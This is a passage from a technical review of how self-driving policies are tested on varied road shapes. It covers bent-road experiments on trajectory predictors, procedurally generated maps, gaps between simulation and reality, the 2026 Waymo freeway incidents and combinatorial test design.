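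Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based driver to handle the new scenarios, so its loss of only 1.8% does not show that written rules work better in unexpected situations.

To find out which changes lowered performance, they compared the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rate (SR) and the driving score (DS), 2·DS·SR/(DS + SR). DS also reflects traffic violations.

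| What changed | Example | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs an unfamiliar behaviour | Stop and wait at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| The car has to steer around something unfamiliar | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| The car has to brake for something unfamiliar | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| The car should ignore the object | Roadworks beside the road | About 4% |

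The models had mostly learned to brake for objects that look roughly like those they were trained on. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. The models did much worse when they had to wait. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the car only had to stop for 60 seconds until the obstacle disappeared, but PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score, even with exact object positions. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

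The largest loss, 53.6%, is not directly comparable with the 7.2%. In three of the four scenarios that require unfamiliar behaviour, the familiar route has no obstacle, so the comparison is between an empty road and a blocked one. The animal scenarios instead compare a pedestrian with an animal. The 53.6% therefore includes the loss from having to react to any obstacle, familiar or not.

The four models scored around 100 on these empty routes without the wall, so they hardly failed on those short stretches of CARLA road until something stood in their lane. This is a strong reason for a developer of one of these models to test obstacles first, although nobody had reshaped those roads to make them difficult.

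Because the road is identical within each pair, Fail2Drive cannot show how much a changed road would reduce performance. The loss from changed objects was 22.8%, but the loss from changed roads could be 2% or 40%. Gerstenecker and colleagues also limit their conclusions to simulation, since good results in CARLA do not guarantee good driving on real streets.

### A factor that few people have tested

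Supporters of road variation can reply that the road seems harmless because so few people have tested its effect. De Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings contain the movements of 109,986 vehicles, but from only six places on German motorways. According to Li and colleagues, 75% of the validation data in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, consists of driving straight ahead without interacting with anyone. A policy that does well on such data has faced few bends as well as few difficult encounters.

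Crash records have the same limitation. Waymo chooses the cities where its cars operate, so its low rate of single-vehicle crashes there doesn't show what would happen on roads the cars have never used.

The reply is strongest when the numbers of tests are very unequal. If a policy passes n independent tests in a row, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a tester might run 10,000 traffic scenarios with 50 failures and 100 generated roads with none. The policy fails in about 0.5% of the traffic scenarios, but its failure rate on roads could be as high as 3%, six times the figure for traffic. Another 900 roads without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3%, with less than a tenth as many runs as the traffic tests. This calculation assumes that the tester draws the roads at random from those the car will meet. It also ignores how much harm each failure causes,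 so traffic may still deserve most of the budget.

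## Does road shape alone expose failures in learned policies?

Whether tests should vary the road as well as the traffic depends on how learned policies behave when only the road changes. The road-generation competitions provide only partial evidence, because the organisers did not report how a second driving function performed on the roads where DAVE-2 failed.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. They tested trajectory predictors, which are networks that forecast where a vehicle will go over the next few seconds. A self-driving car uses these forecasts to plan around other road users, but the predictor does not steer the car.

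### Bending a recorded road

The recordings came from Argoverse, a dataset that covers 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. For each recording, the predictor receives a map of the lanes, two seconds of a vehicle's past movement and the movements of the vehicles around it. It has to forecast the vehicle's path for the next three seconds.

Bahari and colleagues changed the road ahead of the vehicle. They turned the map so that the vehicle drives along the x-axis, then moved every point (x, y) of the lanes to

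(x, y + f(x − b)), with b = 5 metres.

The function f is zero for negative values, so the road behind the vehicle and the first 5 metres ahead of it stay the same. There were three versions of f.

| Version | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | s(x) = α₂·x^α₃ up to x = α₁, then straight on at the angle reached | With α₁ = 10, α₂ = 0.002 and α₃ = 3, the road ends up about 31° away from its old direction |
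| Double turn | s(x) − s(x − β) | With the same bend and β = 10, the road returns to its old direction, 6 metres to one side |
| Ripple | γ₁·(1 − cos(2πγ₂x)) | With γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 0.017, the road swings 12 metres to one side and back every 59 metres |

The same shift applied to the other vehicles, so they stayed on the road.

A vehicle that was driving fast on a straight road might be unable to take the new bend at all. Bahari and colleagues therefore capped its speed at

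v = √(μgR),

where μ is the friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the smallest radius on the altered road. With μ = 0.7 and R = 50 metres, the cap is 18.5 m/s, or 67 km/h. The ripple in the table has a smallest radius of about 15 metres, which limits the vehicle to 36 km/h. If the recorded vehicle was faster than the cap, they slowed its past movement down.

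This limit is generous, allowing a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², more than twice the 3 m/s² that the Aachen group used as its reference. Most drivers would brake well before a 50-metre bend and take it at 45 km/h or less. But in some altered scenes, a vehicle is still doing 67 km/h a quarter of a second before the bend. The vehicle could physically make the turn, but its speed could reasonably lead a predictor to forecast that it will go straight on.

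In the last step, a program tried 60 settings of the three functions for each recording and each predictor, and kept the road on which the largest share of the forecast path was off-road. More sophisticated search methods, such as genetic algorithms, did no better than trying a fixed list of settings.

### The lane follower as a control

The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one point of the forecast path was off the road. The last column uses the worst road across all three functions.

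| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are learned networks. The table understates how well they did on the original roads, because more than 90% of their few errors there came from mistakes in the dataset's map of the drivable area.

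The lane follower is a program that keeps to the middle of the lane and obeys a simple model of how a car moves. It stayed on the road, which it should not have done if the new bends were too sharp for the vehicle's speed or if moving the points had damaged the map. The failures therefore come from the networks. The Aachen scores could not separate a hard road from a weak driving function in this way.

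In scenes where the recorded vehicle was too fast for the new bend, removing the speed cap raised the lane follower's failure rate from 1% to 3% and LaneGCN's from 85% to 92%. Most of LaneGCN's failures would have occurred with or without the cap.

A perfect record on this test does not make the lane follower a good predictor, because it only stays in the lane. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) tested a similar rule that follows the lane at a fixed acceleration. The rule hardly ever left the road, but on the original roads its best forecast was on average 2.4 metres from the vehicle's real path, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 metres for two learned predictors.

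### Why the networks miss the bend

In most of the training recordings, a vehicle's past movement already shows where it is going, because a car halfway round a bend is turning. In the altered scenes, the bend starts after the recorded movement ends, so the map is the only reliable clue. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to extend the past movement and made little use of the map.

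Hallgarten and colleagues repeated the test on LaneGCN and a second network, MultiPath++, and found the same pattern, with forecasts that hardly changed when the road did. They measured the total probability, in percent, that a predictor assigns to paths that leave the road.

| Forecasting method | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
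| MultiPath++ | 1.7 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Fixed acceleration, without a map | 14.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LaneGCN without past movement | 1.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| LaneGCN in lane coordinates | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The third row comes from a formula that ignores the map. The two networks had the full map as input, but they did no better than the formula on most of the altered roads.

The network in the fourth row was trained without past movement and did slightly worse, which suggests that relying too much on past movement is not the whole problem. An unusually fast approach cannot explain its failures either, because the network had no record of the vehicle's approach. More likely, these networks never learned to follow a lane into a bend when the lane was the only sign of the bend, whatever other inputs they received.

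The last row supports this. Hallgarten and colleagues gave LaneGCN every position as distances along the lane and to the side of it. Every bend is a straight line in these coordinates, so a network that extends the past movement will follow the road. The off-road probability fell by more than 90%.

On the original roads, the ordinary LaneGCN looks better than the version in lane coordinates. It has a lower off-road probability and an average error of 0.65 metres, compared with 0.74 metres. A developer who tested only on those roads would choose the ordinary version, which fails on new bends. The ranking reverses on those bends, and this is the strongest argument in these studies for varying the road.

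### How far the result reaches

The figures of 63% to 82% are worst cases. They give the share of scenes for which the program found at least one road that the predictor got wrong, and a car on an ordinary drive would meet such roads much less often. LaneGCN failed in 8% of scenes when Bahari and colleagues allowed only the gentlest bends and in 66% when they allowed the sharpest. Left-hand bends produced more failures than right-hand ones, perhaps because of the mix of bends in the training data.

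The search is only part of the explanation, though. Hallgarten and colleagues describe no search over many settings. They bent each road left and right and reported the worse result, yet most of their figures are still around 60% or higher.

Roads that made one predictor fail also often made the others fail. On the roads where LaneGCN failed, DATF failed 82% of the time and WIMP 61%. DATF was the weakest of the three, and on the roads where it failed, LaneGCN failed only 44% of the time and WIMP 46%. A tester who wants one set of roads for several networks should probably search for roads that make a strong network fail.

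The result is harder to interpret for a policy that drives. In the open-loop test, a predictor makes one forecast, just before the bend. In a real car it would make a new forecast several times a second, and the other vehicle's movement would reveal the bend as soon as that vehicle began to turn, so the error might last less than a second. A driving policy doesn't get this cue because it has to start the turn itself. If it extended its own past movement in the same way, it would go straight on and leave the road. The predictor results make this failure plausible, but only a closed-loop test can show whether it happens.

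The effect is also specific to leaving the road. Bahari and colleagues also counted forecast collisions with other vehicles, which rose only from 0.55% to 1.68%. A fourth function, which merged lanes, led to off-road forecasts in 14% of scenes.

### Similar places in real cities

To find out whether such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues took OpenStreetMap data for New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico and cut 20,000 random squares from each, 200 metres on a side. They used the map-reading part of LaneGCN to turn every square into a list of 128 numbers. For a given altered road, they then searched for the ten squares with the most similar numbers and ran LaneGCN on those.

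LaneGCN forecast off-road paths in all four places, including on South Street in New York, so the failures also occur on real roads. It is unclear how common they are, because Bahari and colleagues give examples of failures and successes but no rate.

Caution is also warranted because OpenStreetMap contains no recorded traffic, so the vehicle and its past movement had to come from another source. The similarity measure also relied on LaneGCN's own map reader, so two roads that count as similar may look quite different to a person. Bahari and colleagues say only that the real places partially resemble the generated ones.

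### Retraining and newer predictors

Bahari and colleagues then trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and altered scenes. Its worst-case failure rate fell from 66% to 46%, and its average error on the original roads stayed at 1.35 metres. The altered roads in the test came from the same three functions as those in the training data, so a network could do better on them without having learned to handle other shapes.

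HPTR, a more recent predictor, has the same weakness. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the test on it with 100 scenes from the larger Argoverse 2 dataset, and the share of off-road forecasts rose from 1.5% to 66%. They then built a version that can only output paths between the left and right edges of the road, and 1% of its forecasts were off-road. These errors arose when the program smoothed the edges.

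In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) trained two other networks, Wayformer and AutoBots, with added penalties for forecasts that leave the road, go against traffic or are too similar to each other. They did not change the networks' design. Off-road errors fell by an average of 47% on original scenes and 37% on altered ones.

The studies use different networks and measures, but the pattern is fairly clear. More data and extra penalties reduced failures by roughly a third, while building the lanes into the input or the output almost eliminated them. Building in the lanes requires a lane map, so the developer of a camera-to-steering network would have to use the weaker remedies or add a component that infers the lanes.

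### Training on one map or a thousand

The best-known experiment on driving policies is by Li, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. They built the simulator PGDrive, which assembles maps from seven kinds of block, including curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, each with random dimensions. If a new block would cross the existing road, the program tries another. After too many failed attempts, it removes the previous block and continues from there.

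The policies were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and for reaching the destination, and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Their inputs were 240 distance measurements in all directions, the distances to the edges of the road, points along the route and the positions of the four nearest vehicles. They received no camera images, so scenery could not affect the result.

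Li and colleagues made seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000, and tested every policy on the same set of unseen maps. Policies trained on one map did well on that map but badly on the unseen ones. As the number of training maps grew, policies reached their destination more often on the unseen maps, and crashed and left the road less often. With the largest sets, they did about as well on unseen maps as on familiar ones. These results held for two learning algorithms, each with five repeats.

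The experiment shows that testing on unseen maps can reveal a weakness that testing on the training maps misses, but it does not establish that road shape was the cause. Each map also had its own traffic, at a density of about one vehicle per 100 metres of lane, so a policy trained on 1,000 maps had also trained on 1,000 arrangements of traffic. The rate of leaving the road is a better sign of trouble with road shape than the crash rate, but a car can also leave the road to avoid another vehicle. A second experiment confirmed that traffic itself matters, since policies trained with varying traffic densities coped better with unusually dense traffic than policies trained with a single density.

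In a third comparison, which is more informative about roads, one policy trained on 300 single-block maps and another on 100 three-block maps, so both practised on 300 blocks. Both learned to drive their training maps, but the second did better on new three-block maps. Practising curves, roundabouts and junctions separately was therefore not enough preparation for driving them in sequence. The Aachen prototype also did poorly on combined roads, so such roads are worth testing for both kinds of driving function.

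*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), PGDrive's successor, reports a less encouraging result. Policies trained on more generated maps again did better on unseen generated maps, but they did no better on 100 real scenes from Waymo's recordings. In another test, each policy trained on 100 scenes, and success on real scenes rose with the share of training scenes that were real.

Road shape is only one possible reason for the failures. In the generated scenes, other vehicles react to the policy's car, but in the real scenes they repeat their recorded movements regardless of what that car does. A policy that relies on other drivers braking may therefore crash in a real scene even if it can handle the road's shape.

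### Unfamiliar layouts and towns

In a more recent experiment, unfamiliar roads were slightly easier than familiar ones. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on 40 street layouts from the Italian city of Parma. The planner receives a picture of the scene from above and outputs acceleration and steering for the next 3.2 seconds. They tested it in closed loop on the same 40 layouts and on 10 others, made up of highway sections and city streets from different parts of the map.

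| Result | Familiar layouts | Unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with a collision | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Drives that stayed on the road throughout | 93.75% | 98% |
| Average share of the route completed | 98.12% | 98.32% |

Much of this result comes from the highways having no sharp turns and traffic that requires fewer close encounters, so it is limited evidence that a learned planner can cope with any road. The highways also differ from the training layouts in speed, at up to 90 km/h, so road shape was not the only thing that changed. Ceresini and colleagues do not give separate results for the unfamiliar city streets, which would have been a better test of shape.

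The planner struggled mainly with sharp turns on the familiar layouts, where it cut the corner and then swung wide. Ceresini and colleagues point to the training data, in which sharp turns were rare and the rule-based driver that the planner imitated sometimes cut corners too. The planner's output format was not the obstacle, since it allows a turning radius as small as 5 metres. Varying the radius of the turns would probably have exposed this fault, which a tester who considered only whether a layout was new would have missed.

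Studies in the CARLA simulator often train a policy in one town and test it in another. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) did this with Town01 and Town02 for policies that receive a view from above, and it calls the comparison descriptive only. This is a mild test of road shape because both are small towns of two-lane streets with T-junctions, as described in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026).

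In Kieto's own experiment, a small network learned from 3.3 hours of driving in Town01 and Town02, then drove in a third town on a curved, multi-lane road with no other traffic. Kieto reports that it followed the unfamiliar road and drove for hours on other empty routes without a collision.

Kieto makes clear that these are observations rather than measurements, and gives no count of routes completed or departures from the road. The network also had considerable help, since it received 25 points along the middle of the lane ahead, taken from the simulator's exact map. While Kieto was recording the training data, the simulator drew such points on the road, where the camera could record them too. The driver that the network imitated kept to 29 km/h, a speed at which a car can take a bend with a radius of 22 metres without exceeding a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². A policy that follows given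 points at low speed is similar to the rule-based lane follower that passed all of Bahari and colleagues' tests, so we can learn little from its success about networks that have to find the road themselves.

Other tests change the route but not necessarily the kind of road. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests policies on ten routes in Town 2 that were not used in training, with pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles present. In its training results, one policy collided in only 8% of episodes, but it had learned to avoid collisions by hardly moving and covered an average of 14 metres. Such a policy would also stay in its lane on almost any bend, so a road test has to measure progress as well as failures.

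### What changed along with the road

The experiments differ most in what else changed when the road did, and in whether a rule-based driver attempted the same roads.

| Experiment | Other traffic | Scenery in the input | Rule-based driver on the same roads | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues' bent roads | Same vehicles, shifted with the road | None | Yes, with no failures | No |
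| DAVE-2 on competition roads | None | Same field and weather | Not reported | Yes |
| PGDrive's unseen maps | New on every map | None | Not reported | Yes |
| Parma's unfamiliar layouts | Different, and faster on highways | None | Not reported | Yes |
| Kieto's third town | None | Different | Not reported | Yes |

Only the tests in the first two rows come close to changing the road alone, and learned networks failed in both. The evidence is strong for predictors, because the lane follower succeeded on every road. The evidence for policies that steer a car comes mainly from one old camera network. The PGDrive and Parma results are consistent with a weakness to road shape but don't separate it from other possible causes, and the results from Kieto's third town suggest that some policies handle new shapes well when they receive the lane as input.

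Researchers could use existing tools to run the missing experiment, a paired test like that of Gerstenecker and colleagues in which only the radius of one bend differs. MetaDrive can keep the sequence of blocks fixed while varying their dimensions, and it can run without traffic. It also includes a rule-based driver that could attempt the same roads.

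## Do failures on generated roads happen on real ones?

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulation. The cause may be a weak policy, but it could also be a road that nobody would build, an artificial image that misled a camera policy, or a simulated vehicle that moved differently from a real one.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways simulation can mislead. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, so engineers spend time on a fault that does not exist. False confidence arises when the driving function passes in simulation but fails in reality. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 105 dealt with perception and 37 with vehicle motion. Only 11 dealt with the realism of the road or its surroundings, so the gap most specific to road variation has received the least attention.

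### Roads that nobody would build

Road generators check whether a road is geometrically possible, not whether an engineer would build it. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues reject roads that cross themselves or run off the map, as Blattner and colleagues do. The 2022 tool competition made similar checks, according to *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022). None of these checks compares the generated road with real ones.

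The bends can be very sharp as a result. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a 70-metre road whose first bend has a curvature of 0.24. If this value is per metre, the radius is about 4.2 metres. The tightest turn most cars can make has a radius of 5 to 6 metres, and a car would have to slow to 13 km/h on this bend to keep its sideways acceleration below 3 m/s². Yet in one of three simulators, a learned policy kept the car in its lane. Either that simulated car turns more tightly than most real ones or it had room to cut the corner. An engineer can learn little about public roads from a failure on such a bend.

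A tester could remove the most extreme generated roads by discarding any with bends sharper than those in a map of real roads, such as the Berlin data that the Aachen group analysed. This would not show whether a combination of features is realistic, such as a tight bend immediately after a long straight, because each Berlin histogram covers only one property. Bahari and colleagues searched for similar real places but reported no rate, so their search does not settle the question either.

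### One road in several simulators

If a policy fails on a road in one simulator, a tester can run the same road in another. Sorokin and colleagues did this with three learned lane-keeping policies: DAVE-2, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) and TCP, which combines camera images with a planned path. They used the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and gave the road the same basic appearance in each.

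On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others, and the rest were false alarms by this measure. When the search ran every road in two simulators and kept only the roads where the policy failed in both, 70% of the failures were confirmed in the final check. This second search has a built-in advantage, because its failures have already occurred in two of the three simulators before that check.

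The averages combine very different results for different policies. Of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey together, 99% held up for DAVE-2 and 98% for the vision transformer, but only 25% for TCP. For TCP, every search with a single simulator did even worse. A pair of simulators that works well for one policy may therefore work poorly for another.

The searches took about 1,395 hours, while rerunning more than 6,000 failing tests to check them took a little over 25 hours, so anyone who reports failures from a road search could reasonably add this check.

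Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because simulators can share flaws. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that simulators that agree with each other may not agree with physical tests.

Biagiola and colleagues tried to measure how well simulators predict results for one particular vehicle, a 1:16-scale model car. They used a digital twin, a simulation designed to match that car, as the reference. They generated 10,260 test roads for three networks that steer from camera images and grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature. They then compared each group's share of failures in BeamNG or Udacity with its share in the twin.

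The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Combining BeamNG and Udacity gave correlations between 0.42 and 0.71, higher than either simulator alone in four of six cases, so combining them mostly helps testers avoid relying on the worse simulator.

To combine the simulators, Biagiola and colleagues multiplied the two failure rates:

p = p₁ · p₂.

In one group of roads, with three bends and a maximum curvature of 0.25, the policy failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG. Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates gives zero, which matches the twin, where the policy passed every test. In another group, with a single bend and a curvature of 0.23, the policy failed every time in both simulators but only half the time in the twin, so the product overstated the danger even though the simulators agreed completely. Multiplying can also understate the danger. If the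 policy fails on the same half of the roads in both simulators, the formula gives 25% instead of 50%.

Training on more realistic images improved driving but did not help with prediction. Biagiola and colleagues also trained versions of the networks on simulator images that another network had converted to look like photographs of a real track. These versions completed 95% of 25 test roads in the twin, compared with 69% for the versions trained on plain images. But the correlations between the single simulators and the twin fell from 0.43–0.73 to 0.34–0.52, possibly because the improved networks failed less often, which left fewer failures to compare.

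### A small car on a real track

A digital twin is still a simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a simulator from the same open-source project, Donkey Car, with a small physical car on indoor tracks. It tested a DAVE-2 network and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar.

The experiment had two set-ups between full simulation and reality. In the first, the real car moved around the room but its driving function received only simulated sensor data. In the second, known as mixed reality, the driving function received real sensor data with virtual objects added. Comparing the four set-ups helps separate errors in the image from errors in the vehicle's motion.

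The first room had a track with seven bends. The easy version had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard version had one on a bend and another just after it. The second room had a different track and an unfamiliar background. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Driving function and layout | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Real car and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
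| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The car failed five times in 29 runs in full simulation and seven times in 29 real runs, but no driving function failed on the same layout in both.

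Camera images were the main cause of the differences between simulated and real results. On the hard layout, DAVE-2 kept failing when a real car replaced the simulated one, but stopped failing once it received real camera images. In the second room, by contrast, DAVE-2 drove the track's shape without trouble in simulation but left the real track every time, probably because of the unfamiliar surroundings. The modular system completed all eight real runs on the hard layout after the researchers replaced its lidar detections with the obstacles' true positions, so its earlier failures there had come from perception.

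The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. The real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres in both directions. A real car with such uneven steering could run wide on a left-hand bend that it handles well in simulation. Comparing left-hand and right-hand bends in simulation can therefore miss faults in the vehicle unless the simulator reproduces them.

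These results show that a simulator can both predict failures that don't happen on the real track and miss ones that do, even when its designers copied the track and the vehicle. But they come from a small indoor car on three layouts that combined bends with obstacles, with at most eight runs per set-up, so they don't establish how often simulated failures on empty roads are false alarms for a full-size car.

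Mixed reality could also let testers vary the road for a real car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco drew virtual lane markings into real camera images to check how well they lined up with the real ones. On a large empty test area, a tester could use the same technique to present bends of different radii. The lines would still be artificial, but the light, camera noise and vehicle motion would be real.

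### Whether people find the failures dangerous

A simulated failure could also be accurate but harmless, for example if a wheel crosses a line where nobody would mind. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5. The generator Frenetic produced the roads. Participants watched some drives on a screen and others through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car or from the driver's seat.

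Participants generally rated failing tests as less safe than passing ones, and obstacles lowered the ratings further. So leaving the lane is a reasonable sign that people will judge a drive dangerous, but a car that stays in its lane may still be driving unsafely. In one of Birchler and colleagues' examples, the car passes the lane test while ignoring a speed bump at 50 km/h and heading towards solid posts. In another, it passes despite running a red light.

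Such ratings can help a tester choose better pass criteria but not identify false alarms, because a viewer who sees a car leave the road cannot tell whether a real car would have done the same.

### Rebuilt and generated worlds

Roads built from hand-defined parameters, like the Aachen group's, have exact dimensions but artificial scenery. Newer simulators start from real recordings. Some rebuild a recorded place, for example by neural rendering. Others are generative world models, networks that produce the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions.

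A simulation rebuilt from a real drive is most reliable close to that drive. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues argued that testers cannot validate a simulation as a whole and can only check it locally, by reproducing a real drive and then making small changes. Even reproducing the drive is difficult. In their example, a car cuts in ahead of a prototype travelling at 100 km/h, and the prototype's sensors place the car about 1.4 metres too far away. If the simulation uses the car's true position, the driving function receives information it never had on the road and behaves differently. They therefore recommend reproducing the sensor errors too.

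Their work concerned traffic, but the same reasoning applies to bends. If a tester makes a recorded bend slightly tighter, the recording already contains most of what the camera would see. Turning a straight road into a hairpin requires the simulator to generate views that no camera recorded.

In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a British report from 2022, Zhang proposes checking the simulated copy of an unaltered road against lidar scans of the real place. An altered road can't be checked this way because there is no real place to scan. Researchers could instead record a junction before its reconstruction, alter the simulated copy to match the new design, and compare the simulated drives with real ones after the junction reopens.

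A generative world model could in principle take a lane layout as input and generate images of a road that was never recorded. The tester must then check whether the images match the layout. If a policy leaves its lane on a bend that was meant to have a radius of 30 metres, the cause may be that the model drew the bend with a radius of 20 metres.

| Kind of simulation | Can the tester change the road? | How far from recorded roads is it believable? | Who has checked? |
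|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-parameterised | Yes, with exact dimensions | Shape is exact at any distance, appearance is artificial throughout | University groups, by comparing simulators and with small cars |
| Rebuilt from recordings | Small changes are the safest | Probably only near the recorded drive | Mostly checks on recorded scenes, not on altered roads |
| Generative world model | In principle, if it accepts a layout | Unknown | No published check of altered roads for the companies' systems is apparent |

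The last row reflects how little self-driving companies publish. Biagiola and colleagues named Waymo's Simulation City, Wayve's Infinity Simulator and Waabi World as examples of expensive in-house simulators, and noted that companies are reluctant to disclose them.

Academic work is only slightly more informative. In the October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 14 studies used diffusion models to make simulation more realistic and six used neural rendering, but these counts do not show whether any of the studies changed the road. The review excludes industrial reports, so companies may have done checks it does not cover. Even the published work would be hard for outsiders to repeat, since 80% of the studies reported no public code, data or other material. As of late 2026, a company that wants to use a world model as evidence about new road shapes would have to supply the validation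 itself.

### Road-layout incidents in public service

The freeway incidents that led California to restrict Waymo in November 2026 involved roads with temporary layout changes. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three driverless cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame while workers and equipment were there. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade.

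On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after a series of incidents. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. After the order, it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt of the year.

| Event in 2026 | What the car had to deal with | Type of change |
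|---|---|---|
| Pause in freeway service, May | Construction zones | Temporary road layout (layer 3) |
| Highway 101 incident | Active construction zone | Temporary road layout (layer 3), with workers and equipment (layer 4) |
| Interstate 280 incident | Police vehicles blocking traffic | Other road users (layer 4) |

Waymo had already paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve its cars' response to construction zones. The Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to the department. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions that the order also came after a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles.

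None of the events in the table involved permanent road geometry, so a test campaign that varied only curve radii, lane widths and junction angles would have missed all of them, however many roads it generated.

This doesn't show that permanent geometry is harmless, because an operator can drive a fixed road many times before offering rides on it and can leave out roads that cause trouble. The clearest real-world evidence on permanent geometry still comes from the supervised test drives in South Korea and Spain.

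Engineers could extend road variation to cover construction zones. A template could close a lane, shift the others sideways and vary the length of the taper, just as existing templates vary the radius of a bend. The tester would also have to decide what the driving function's map contains, because at real roadworks the stored map may still show the old lanes. In a set-up like the Aachen group's, a tester could reproduce this by changing the simulated road and leaving the driving function's map unchanged. To drive safely, the driving function would have to detect the conflict and follow the cones.

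## Can results be extended to untested roads and to roads with traffic?

Suppose a tester describes a road with six parameters, such as curve radius, lane width and slope, and tries ten values of each. This gives a million roads, which would take one simulator about 694 days at one minute per run. A hundred simulators would need a week, but adding a seventh parameter would raise that to ten weeks, and an eighth to almost two years. The tester would have to repeat the runs for every retrained version of the policy, and the values between the ten chosen for each parameter would still be untested. Any claim that a policy is safe across a range of roads therefore covers some roads on which it was never tested.

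### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing is a common way to reduce the number of runs, and *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) still calls it a cornerstone of the field. The tester runs the policy on a short list of roads in which every pair of parameter values occurs at least once. For example, the tightest bend appears with each lane width, and the steepest slope appears with each bend radius. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) calls such a list a covering array.

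With ten values per parameter, any two parameters have 100 combinations of values, and each run covers only one of them, so the list needs at least 100 runs. It may not need many more, because each run also covers one combination for each of the other 14 pairs of parameters. The runs would then take about two hours instead of 694 days.

Three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and the list's 100 runs include at most 100 of them. If a policy leaves its lane only on one particular combination of radius, lane width and slope, the list probably doesn't include that combination. A pass also shows only that a pair of values is safe with one setting of the other four parameters.

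According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation*, studies of real software have found that testing combinations of two to four inputs reveals more than 90% of failures. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 10,000 runs, or a week on one simulator. But the 90% figure comes from software in general and may not hold for learned policies, because a network's steering can depend on its whole input at once. The paper recommends adding other tests, such as random ones, and its own tool searches for failures along the continuous parameters.

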